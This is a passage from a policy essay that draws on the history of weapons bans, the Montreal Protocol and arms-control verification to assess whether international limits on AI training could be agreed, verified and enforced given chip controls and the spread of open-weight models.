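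Watts concedes that politics and culture may matter more than the weapon's own characteristics, and that limits on a weapon's use can work even where a ban would fail. Another weakness is that he drew his criteria from the cases they are meant to explain. Hindsight is especially likely to bias judgments of effectiveness, since a weapon that armies have abandoned soon looks ineffective, partly because nobody has kept improving it.

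### When states want limits and when limits work

In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth build on Watts's work and separate whether a limit on a weapon is desirable from whether it is feasible. Desirability depends on the weapon's military value and its "horribleness", which covers needless suffering, indiscriminate harm and danger to political stability. Each government weighs its wish to keep the weapon against its wish to deny it to enemies.

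Whether a restriction is feasible depends on whether states can clearly define what is forbidden, comply in practice and check that others comply. It also helps if only a few states have to agree. Simple bans have usually lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. The main exceptions are the complicated missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which needed only two parties and governed peacetime arsenals, so neither side had to follow them during combat.

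Scharre and Lamberth agree that most successful bans cover weapons of modest value, but they think states sometimes limit valuable weapons too. Fear of retaliation in kind can make a useful weapon not worth using. In their survey, a rule's legal status made almost no difference to whether states obeyed it.

### Lasers, submarines and bombers

States gave up little when they banned blinding lasers, a rare case of banning a weapon before anyone had deployed it. Sweden had proposed a ban years earlier, but other governments rejected it, partly because they feared losing the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs. The United States resisted limits until 1995. The protocol that states adopted that year forbids only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept their rangefinders, target designators and "dazzlers", which blind a person temporarily. Watts adds that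 a blinding laser needs a direct line of sight, so it reaches few targets that a rifle cannot.

The public cared much more about submarines. The American delegation to the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 received 400,000 letters and telegrams calling for restraints, and only 4,000 in favour of unrestricted use. Britain, which had a large surface fleet to protect, later argued for abolishing submarines. Delegates in Washington drafted rules requiring submarines to stop a merchant ship, search it and bring everyone aboard to safety before sinking it. Those rules never took effect, but naval powers accepted similar ones in 1930 and 1936.

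A submarine that obeyed the rules gave up its main advantage, staying hidden. On the surface it was slow and fragile, and it had no room for another ship's crew. No major naval power kept to the rules in the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor. Germany could not defeat the British surface fleet, and no other weapon gave it a comparable chance of cutting Britain's supply lines.

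Limits on bombing failed for similar reasons. In 1899 states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, when balloons had little military use. They renewed the declaration in 1907, when aircraft were improving, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify it. According to CNAS, Hitler at first refrained from bombing British cities because he feared reprisals. That restraint ended in 1940 after German crews hit central London by mistake and Britain bombed Berlin in return.

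After France fell, bombing was almost the only way Britain could strike Germany directly. At night, its crews could not aim at anything much smaller than a city. An official review in 1941 found that only one in three of the aircraft that reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Guided bombs have since given well-equipped air forces an alternative to destroying whole districts. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions prohibits such area bombing, and those air forces give up much less by obeying it than Britain would have in 1941.

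### The limited value of poison gas

Poison gas is the usual example of a weapon that states renounced because it was not very useful. The armies of the First World War fired as many as 66 million gas shells, injuring or killing over a million soldiers. Yet wounds from conventional weapons were 10 to 12 times more likely to be fatal than gas injuries, according to the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. The institute quotes the official British history's conclusion that gas "made war uncomfortable … to no purpose." Against soldiers with good masks, an equal weight of high explosive causes more casualties, so gas takes up guns and transport that an army could put to better use.

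The historian Bret Devereaux takes this argument further in ACOUP's *Why Don’t We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020). He observes that the few governments that still use gas do not have first-rate militaries. A modern army survives by moving, spreading out and hiding, which makes it a poor target for gas. It also has accurate conventional weapons that do more damage than gas, so it loses little by giving gas up.

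Gas has some military value. Troops who expect it must fight in masks and heavy suits, which slow them down and make their aim worse. Watts cites research in which soldiers made 17 to 23 per cent more mental errors after seven hours in protective clothing in the heat. In the Second World War, Germany had nerve agents far deadlier than any chemical weapon from the First, but did not use them in battle. Fear that the Allies had them too explains this better than a lack of military value.

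War on the Rocks, a military affairs site, argues that chemical and biological agents have been valuable against insurgents, as in Rhodesia and Syria. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, Japan used it in China and Iraq used it against Iran, mainly against people with poor protection and little ability to retaliate with gas. The value of gas therefore depends on who has it and whom they are fighting, and a weak army facing an unprotected enemy may have no other weapon as effective.

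The powerful states whose agreement mattered most for banning chemical and biological weapons had other, better weapons. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), political scientist Robert Trager says that this made the chemical and biological treaties easier to reach and monitoring less essential. Only the chemical treaty includes inspections, which he attributes to the greater battlefield value of chemical weapons.

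### Replacing CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known case of countries giving up a useful and profitable technology. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The protocol originally required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required them to stop almost completely by 1996 and gave developing countries until 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

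The timing depended largely on how easily CFCs could be replaced in each use. Cheap alternatives for spray cans already existed, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder. DuPont, the largest producer, had studied substitutes in the 1970s but cut back the work when it saw no market for them. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes within about five years if regulation created enough demand. The treaty created that demand, set up a fund to help poorer countries switch, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Asthma inhalers were exempted for years afterwards because no good alternative was ready.

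A substitute therefore does not have to be on sale when governments agree to a ban, because the prospect of a ban can lead companies to invest in developing it. Substitutes may also cause new problems. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

A country that refused to join the Montreal Protocol and kept making CFCs got cheaper refrigerators, but CFCs, unlike weapons, gave it no power over its neighbours. DuPont, the largest producer, also had a commercial reason to support the rules because it could hope to sell the replacements.

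### Have major powers ever given up something they needed?

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) makes a stronger version of the claim. It finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Smaller states have accepted such limits, but many of them, including some that abandoned nuclear programmes, had a major power's protection as a substitute.

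The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a substitute can make a ban easier to accept without removing the temptation to break it. British analysts thought germ weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of the hydrogen bomb. Germ weapons could also harm the side that used them, and banning them denied poorer states a cheap weapon of mass destruction. This explains why the major powers signed, but not why the Soviet Union then ran a huge secret programme despite having thousands of nuclear warheads.

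Several other treaties might seem to contradict the claim.

| Agreement | What major powers limited | What they could still use | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Number and size of battleships and aircraft carriers | Cruisers, submarines and land-based aircraft | Japan gave notice in 1934; the limits lapsed after 1936 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | Underground testing continued for decades |
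| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | The threat of retaliation | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Longer-range missiles, and missiles on ships and aircraft | The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Data from old tests, and computer simulation | It never entered into force, but the five largest nuclear powers stopped announced tests |

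The naval treaty limited the most powerful warships of its day, and Britain, the United States and Japan scrapped ships to comply. But it capped existing fleets and left the three countries free to compete in building cruisers. The treaty is good evidence that rivals can limit quantities of a weapon, but weaker evidence that they can stop a technology from developing.

Missile defence is a more serious challenge. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the ABM Treaty as a limit on deployment, but it also barred the United States and the Soviet Union from developing or testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, and it lasted thirty years. Their better reply is that the defences barely worked. An attacker could overwhelm them by adding warheads, which cost less than interceptors, and the United States withdrew once the technology began to look practical. But neither side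 could be sure in 1972 that defences would remain poor for so long, so the treaty is still a partial counterexample.

Nuclear testing comes closest to contradicting the claim. The United States stopped testing in 1992 after more than 1,000 tests. China stopped in 1996 after about 45, so it gave up more of its chance to improve its warheads. Both halts lasted for decades without a treaty in force, though in October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered American testing to resume. The halts limited how much each country could improve its warheads, but both countries kept warheads they knew would explode.

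The claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues accurately describes the historical record, but it is too flexible to be a general law. Almost every weapon has some partial substitute, so a defender of the claim can find one after any successful treaty. Few technologies have been powerful and distinctive enough to test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves say that "intelligent" technology has no precedent either, and that it might lead to unprecedented political arrangements.

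### What AI is worth and what could replace it

Spending roughly indicates how much people expect from AI. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it for AI data centres. The US Defense Department requested about $13 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, and in July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Governments decide whether to accept limits based on the value they expect, though the returns may turn out smaller than investors and generals hope. CNAS warned in 2022 that belief in AI as a "game-changing" technology could block agreement even where the hype exceeded actual use.

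By Watts's criteria, AI mostly belongs with the weapons that are hard to regulate. Armed forces already use it, many governments expect it to be effective, and it could upset the balance of power. Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and say that a pledge of "no AI" would resemble a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. They consider limits on particular military uses more realistic, since states managed to restrict some products of industrial chemistry, such as gas and exploding bullets, without giving up chemistry.

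Manheim proposes a pause that would spare existing systems, so people would give up only what the next models could do beyond the current ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that extra nuclear warheads were worth little once each superpower could survive an attack and strike back, which made it easier to agree on cuts. They say nobody knows whether AI will reach a similar point of diminishing returns. If each new generation of models speeds up research in many fields, including weapons research, stopping will mean giving up more as time passes.

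Narrow AI could provide some of the benefits lost in a pause. A narrow system handles one kind of task, such as AlphaFold's prediction of protein shapes. Such systems work well where there is plenty of data and a clear measure of success, as in weather forecasting or reading medical scans. A ban on more general models might also draw money into narrow ones, as the Montreal Protocol drew money into new refrigerants.

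Narrow AI systems substitute less well for general models when customers want one system for many tasks. A business that uses one model to write software, answer letters and analyse contracts would need several narrow products and someone to connect them. A tool that only advises also cannot match an agent where waiting for human approval takes too long. The market has recently moved towards general models, which are taking over work such as translation that specialised systems used to do.

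Narrow systems can also be dangerous. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company, used their molecule-finding software to search for toxic substances, and within hours it had generated 40,000 candidates. Some were known nerve agents, and the software predicted that many others would be even more poisonous than those. A policy that favours narrow AI would still have to restrict some narrow systems.

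For countries that do not build leading models, access to someone else's may be a better substitute. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest offering it through an API, which lets outsiders use a model without holding its weights. Hospitals and businesses would get much of the economic benefit, but a defence ministry would find API access less attractive because the supplier could cut it off in a crisis. It would not help the leading countries, which would have to stop building the models themselves. They would need a substitute that protected them against a rival that secretly kept building, and narrow AI could do that only if the rival's more general systems brought no large military advantage.

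## Telling permitted from forbidden activity without exposing secrets

A state that fears a rival's secret programme can ask for inspections, but inspectors also see things unrelated to the agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to limits on arms. Two rivals could avoid the expense of an arms race by agreeing to keep the existing balance of power. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why they rarely do so, because a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections. On this account, states refuse inspections because any thorough enough to reassure an enemy would also help it attack.

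### The two limits on inspection

Coe and Vaynman model one state that could arm in secret and another that wants to prevent it. Let p be the chance that the second state detects cheating within a given period. The transparency requirement sets a minimum for p, below which cheating is worth the risk. The security requirement sets a maximum. Above it, the inspecting state knows so much that it would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement. An agreement that depends on inspection is possible only if some level of openness satisfies both:

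minimum that deters cheating ≤ p ≤ maximum that is safe for the inspected state

An agreement needs more inspection if a secret programme could succeed quickly or if the weapon would greatly change the balance of power. States can accept less inspection if inspectors would come across many other secrets.

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how the limits interact. Suppose a secret programme costs 2 units a year and has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding within the year. Success would leave the cheating state 100 units better off than punishment would. A year of cheating then has an expected gain of 0.2 × 100 − 2 = 18. The state loses the agreement, which is worth 30 units to it, if the programme succeeds, since the new weapon becomes known, or if the programme fails and the other side detects it. If p is the chance of detecting a failed programme, the expected loss is (0.2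 + 0.8p) × 30, or 6 + 24p. This reaches 18 when p is 0.5, so the other side needs at least a 50 per cent chance of detection to deter cheating.

Now suppose the agreement is worth 40 to the inspecting state. Without inspections, its satellites and spies give it a 20 per cent chance of detecting a violation, and breaking the agreement would be worth 20 to it. Each further ten percentage points of detection require more access, and what the inspectors learn adds 5 to the value of breaking the agreement. That value reaches 40 when the chance of detection is 60 per cent, so any level between 50 and 60 per cent works. If the sites hold more secrets and each step adds 10, the safe maximum drops to 40 per cent, below the 50 per cent needed, and no agreement is possible. Satellites good enough to give a 50 per cent chance on their own would solve the problem, because the inspected state would not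 have to open anything.

In the model, rivals could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, no matter how tempting the weapon. With near-perfect monitoring, a state would gain no more by cheating than by arming without an agreement, and both sides would save money until one cheated. But this assumes that arming only costs money. That is roughly true of battleships, whereas companies sell the AI models they train, so a halt on AI would reduce their income as well as their expenses.

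Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three rivalries, including the one among the great powers between the world wars. The naval treaties of that period needed no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build in a yard that spies could watch. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, since civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers. Britain resisted, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were. Even at sea, outside observers could miss how large a ship was. Germany declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons but built it at nearly 42,000.

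Iraq, another of their cases, had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the weapons work also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while helping his opponents plot against him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 invasion.

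The third case is the Cold War. The three arms races together account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but this doesn't show that fear of inspectors caused that much spending. A government that dislikes a limit for other reasons can also cite the risk of espionage as an excuse to reject it.

### Distinguishability and integration

Some technologies leave more room between the two limits than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the variation with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how closely they must look. Distinguishability depends on the technology's physical appearance, how much its military and civilian development overlap, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version. Integration is how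 widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, with "niche" technologies having few uses, and it determines how much else inspectors would learn.

| Type of technology | Obstacle to agreement | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, niche | Little difficulty in detecting breaches or protecting secrets | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits agreed |
| Indistinguishable, niche | Inspectors must look closely but learn little else | 6 | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections |
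| Distinguishable, integrated | Inspections would expose a lot, but distant observation may be enough | 16 | Warships: limits without inspections |
| Indistinguishable, integrated | Inspectors must look closely and would learn a lot | 5 | Anti-satellite weapons: repeated talks failed |

Vaynman and Volpe drew their 29 cases from 24 weapon technologies of the industrial era, dividing some into periods because the technology changed. They used a written codebook to grade each technology high or low on distinguishability, military integration and civilian integration. They then examined negotiating records to see whether problems of detection or secrecy had shaped the outcome. Arms control failed for nearly every technology that was both indistinguishable and integrated, a combination they call the "dead zone".

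Their argument assumes other things are equal, and they accept that the balance of power and domestic politics also affect the outcome. They left out components and manufacturing tools. In an illustrative list of excluded items, they grade semiconductors and high-performance computers as indistinguishable and highly integrated, which would put both in the dead zone. But they warn that counting such items would exaggerate the support for their theory, because states had little reason to limit them anyway.

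The evidence has other weaknesses: the technologies were graded with knowledge of how negotiations had turned out, and a high-or-low scale hides large differences. Some cases aren't evidence either way. For example, victors restricted airships and torpedoes after wars, when the loser had little choice.

Long-range missiles are one of only two cases in the most favourable group. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and demanded inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected. In 1972 the two countries agreed limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that the Soviet Union had begun to put its missiles in underground silos, so they no longer looked like space rockets on open launch pads. Both changes happened within a few years of each other, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

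### How four inspection systems have performed

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors measure the material, check the layout of the plants and keep them under surveillance. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted this because nuclear sites are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967 West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but it also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow. The treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to open their weapons programmes to inspection, so it is weak evidence that rivals of equal strength would accept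 such scrutiny.

The original system concentrated on declared facilities and, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed its programme, governments agreed on stronger rules, called Additional Protocols, that make it easier for the IAEA to investigate undeclared sites. The paper finds no known major failure of the stronger system, or of the strongest systems for missile limits and nuclear test bans. But these systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violation, and the record would not include undiscovered ones.

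The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 comes closer to an agreement between equals. The missiles it banned travelled on mobile launchers that could evade satellites, so each side needed inspectors on the other's territory. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept the proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to secret American factories.

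American negotiators solved this by proposing less inspection, with permanent monitoring at only one production site and a sensor to check missiles as they left. The sensor could identify a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman also write that new political leaders in Moscow came to believe military secrecy was protecting incompetence more than strength. Both the sensor and the leaders' new view widened the range of acceptable inspections. By 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, with each side's inspectors watching the other's work.

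On-site inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile from 2008. American intelligence agencies had detected it without inspectors, but Russia still did not give the missile up.

The nerve agent sarin is a clear, odourless liquid, like many industrial chemicals, and ordinary plants can make ingredients for weapons. Only small specialised units handled chemical weapons, so inspections would reveal little about the rest of an army, but they could expose the trade secrets of a huge civilian industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, addresses this risk through "managed access", which lets inspectors enter a site but allows its operators to lock up data and cover sensitive equipment. Chemical companies helped to design the procedures. They were already used to government inspectors,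 and many of their processes were too old to be valuable secrets.

By 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors had less success with undeclared weapons. Investigators held Syria's air force responsible for chemical attacks carried out after the country joined in 2013. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, but no government did so in the convention's first 25 years.

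Negotiators deliberately left verification out of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union would not have accepted on-site inspections, and American officials, who saw little military value in germ weapons, thought it had little reason to cheat. They were wrong about Soviet intentions. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The United States suspected a weapons programme but had no right under the convention to inspect the laboratory.

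Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would endanger company secrets and research on defences against biological attack. Some developing countries also wanted fewer export controls on biological equipment, but Western governments refused to give up those controls. Biotechnology made inspection difficult, but the disputes over trade and defence research were political, and compromises on them might have made a protocol possible without any change in the technology.

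Chemical technology and modern biotechnology have the same grades in the dataset, but only chemical technology has an inspection system. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to the biotechnology industry's newer, more valuable secrets and its stronger opposition to inspections. Their explanation is plausible, but the grades alone would not have predicted the difference. By this reasoning, the leading AI companies resemble biotechnology firms more than chemical manufacturers, because they compete using methods that may be only months old.

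### Chips, training runs and finished models

How well an inspector can tell permitted from forbidden AI depends on what the rule covers. A single chip is small and has many uses, but thousands of chips in one place are much easier to find. Daley (2026), chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, notes in the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative* that a large training cluster needs power, cooling and networking on an industrial scale. Satellites can spot the buildings that house these clusters, and an agreement could require their operators to keep records of how they use the chips.

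This visibility counts against a claim in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance. Dasdan argues that AI is unfavourable on every dimension that helped states restrain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and he lists "verification impossibility" among the reasons. But large data centres are easier to find than a small germ weapons laboratory, and he counts biological weapons as an example of successful restraint. His claim is stronger if it refers to what happens inside the building, because the same cluster may serve shoppers in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon, and an aerial photograph cannot show the difference.

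Inspectors need more information to enforce a rule on training runs. Daley considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare and monitor every run above a set amount of compute. Each side would get warning of the other's progress, but the agreement would not cap that progress. To confirm the size of a run, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work.

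Technical methods might confirm the size of a run while hiding its other details, much as the INF sensor identified a missile type. For example, chips could produce cryptographic proof of how much computation they had done. Daley asks for "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can check exactly what information the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in a few narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a determined government. The monitor could also extract more from harmless-looking records by combining them with satellite images, job advertisements and data on power use, or by storing them until better AI tools are available.

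He therefore expects a feedback loop. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Its rival's politicians cite that doubt to demand more access, and the demand makes the government more afraid of spying. Improvements in AI make the problem worse, because analysis that detects a banned run can also uncover unrelated secrets. Better monitoring can therefore reduce the chance of agreement, but only if it exposes secrets faster than it settles doubts about compliance. The INF sensor settled doubts faster than it exposed secrets.

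A broader rule could reduce the access inspectors need. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian and military. That would have been easier to check than a limit on armoured forces, but it would have deprived each country of its lorries and tractors. Similarly, if all AI training above a certain size were halted, inspectors would need to know only whether a large run was taking place, not what the model was for, but civilian developers would have to stop too. Many governments find limits on military AI easier to accept, but those limits are harder to verify.

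Finished models are the hardest to inspect. A model's weights fit on ordinary storage devices, and the same file can help a bank find flaws in its own software or help an attacker exploit them. Converting the model to military use may take only new instructions or some extra training. Giving inspectors a copy of the weights would hand them what the owner most wants to protect. If they could only question the model, they would learn less and would also need proof that the owner had not substituted another model for the test.

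Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements on military AI to fail because of these difficulties, and suggest that states regulate behaviour instead. Such a rule might forbid AI-assisted attacks on power grids. Other states could observe a breach, but only after the damage was done, so the rule would give little protection if the first breach could be catastrophic. Their pessimism applies less to a general halt on large training runs, because inspectors would not have to distinguish military systems from civilian ones.

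### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Mauricio Baker is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He considers rules on training with thousands of specialised chips, and argues that suitable preparations could make the main problems of verifying compliance no harder than those that nuclear negotiators managed. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear missiles, so governments might agree to disclose where their data centres are, even if they dislike doing so. He roughly estimates that inspections would directly cost no more than nuclear safeguards.

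The preparations are demanding. Engineers would need secure ways to check chips without revealing the owner's data, at a price companies would accept. Governments would need to start with a limited inspection system that they could expand. Baker bases this second step on the history of nuclear inspections, which began with research reactors and later extended to all of a country's nuclear facilities. His conclusion is therefore conditional, because it does not show that the chip methods will work or that governments will want an agreement.

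The amount of material needed for a nuclear bomb changes slowly, so the IAEA can plan its inspections around quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. No comparable figure exists for AI, because a fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Models can also gain new abilities by using more compute to answer a question, without a new training run. An inspector could therefore correctly report that every training run was below the limit while the models became more dangerous.

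Governments would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Daley uses the 1963 nuclear test ban talks to show why science cannot settle this. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, but neither number came from a technical calculation. Opponents of a ban could always describe another way to hide a test. That year's treaty left out underground tests, the ones that would have needed intrusive inspections.

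Daley accepts that AI regulation can borrow methods from nuclear arms control but doubts that the incentives are the same. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides had similar arsenals and neither could escape retaliation. If a lead in AI might last and prove decisive, the country ahead would have reason to refuse monitoring, even if inspectors could verify every training run without learning anything else.

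## How fast a technology spreads

Arms agreements usually take years to negotiate, and every actor that acquires the technology in the meantime is another one the agreement has to bind. The time available depends on how fast people publish, steal or rediscover the method, how fast better tools and methods lower the cost of production, and how fast finished copies multiply. The speed of copying depends on what each new copy requires.

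Authorities slow the spread of a technology through control points, which are materials, machines, places or groups of people that the technology needs and that authorities can monitor or withhold. A control point may slow the making of a technology without slowing its copying.

| Technology | Spread of knowledge | Fall in cost | Growth in copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Basic bomb physics public since 1945 | Slow, over decades | Limited by the output of large plants |
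| Pathogens | Many genomes public; laboratory skill spreads slowly | Fast, as DNA synthesis improves | Days, from a small sample |
| AI model weights | Fast, through papers, staff and published models | About 3 to 60 times a year | Hours to copy, though running a copy takes chips |

### Fissile material, pathogens and model weights

The knowledge behind nuclear weapons spread early. The US government published an outline of its bomb project in August 1945. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from open sources, and they produced a credible design within three years.

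The harder part of building an atomic bomb was getting fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget went to the plants that made it. Over roughly three decades, gas centrifuges cut the electricity used in enrichment about fiftyfold. By a common estimate, the compute needed to train an AI model to a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, it falls fiftyfold in under four years.

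AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. The article identifies no such input for AI. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers to China. According to the article, export controls are likely to delay competitors but not stop them.

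Its claim is too strong for training, since advanced chips still come from very few manufacturers, but it is more convincing for finished models. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, whereas a trained model can be copied without the chips used to train it. Peter Barnett (not the Barnett of Mechanize) works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates a halt to the most advanced AI. He writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Withholding chips can therefore delay a new model by years while barely slowing the copying of an existing one.

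Much of the knowledge needed to make pathogens is public, and pathogens are easy to copy. In 2002 American researchers announced that they had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, and DNA synthesis has become much cheaper since. Anyone with a living sample can grow more, and some organisms spread on their own. The need for practical skill has been a stronger barrier. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody developed the disease.

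A model's weights already incorporate most of the skill that went into making it, so anyone who copies the weights file gets the model without repeating the work. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published one of the largest such files in July 2026. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, stored mostly at four bits each. They take up 1.4 terabytes, and extra data brings the download to about 1.56 terabytes, which takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection. If everyone with the file passed it to one new person every three and a half hours, one copy would become more than a thousand in a day and a half.

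Most of those copies would go unused because of the hardware needed to run them. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the browser maker Mozilla lists a setup with 64 or more specialised chips for running Kimi K3, and other software needs at least eight of Nvidia's most powerful processors. The best open model that runs on a single processor scored 23 points below the leading model on the index Mozilla used. But the hardware needed for any given level of performance soon shrinks. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards are a year or less behind the leading systems.

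### How far open-weight models lag

A developer can keep a model's weights secret and sell access to it (a closed model) or publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model). The time it takes for an open-weight model to match the best closed one is a rough measure of how long only a few developers control a new capability.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the number of days since a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

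Government testers have found longer delays. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and placed it about eight months behind the leading models. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. Some of CAISI's tests were not public, which makes them harder to train for. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, performed about as well as a closed model from the previous December.

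The gap matters more for hacking than for most skills, because attackers can use a new ability immediately. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the same model four to seven months behind, and had earlier found a gap of six to ten months for older open models. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. These estimates are too close together, and their methods too different, to show whether the gap is closing.

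All of them measure the delay from a closed model's public release. As Raschka notes, companies may use a model privately for months before releasing it, so the delay since the capability first existed is longer. Even with some months added, keeping the leading companies' weights secret would probably keep a capability from the public for about a year at most.

The lag also depends on choices by a small number of companies, most of them Chinese. If the Chinese government stopped its companies from publishing weights, the public would fall further behind, though the companies would not. The rule could not recall weights already released. CAISI points out that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its safeguards. Peter Barnett adds that there is no reliable way to prove to another state that every copy of a model is gone.

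### How quickly the required compute falls

Actors without access to a leading model's weights can train their own models, and this gets cheaper each year as better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Researchers can measure this algorithmic progress by holding capability fixed and seeing how much less compute later models use, or by holding compute fixed and seeing how much more capable later models are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried both. Among models with similar compute budgets, it found yearly gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

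Other estimates vary almost as much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that the required compute halves every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.83 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, and Peter Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60.

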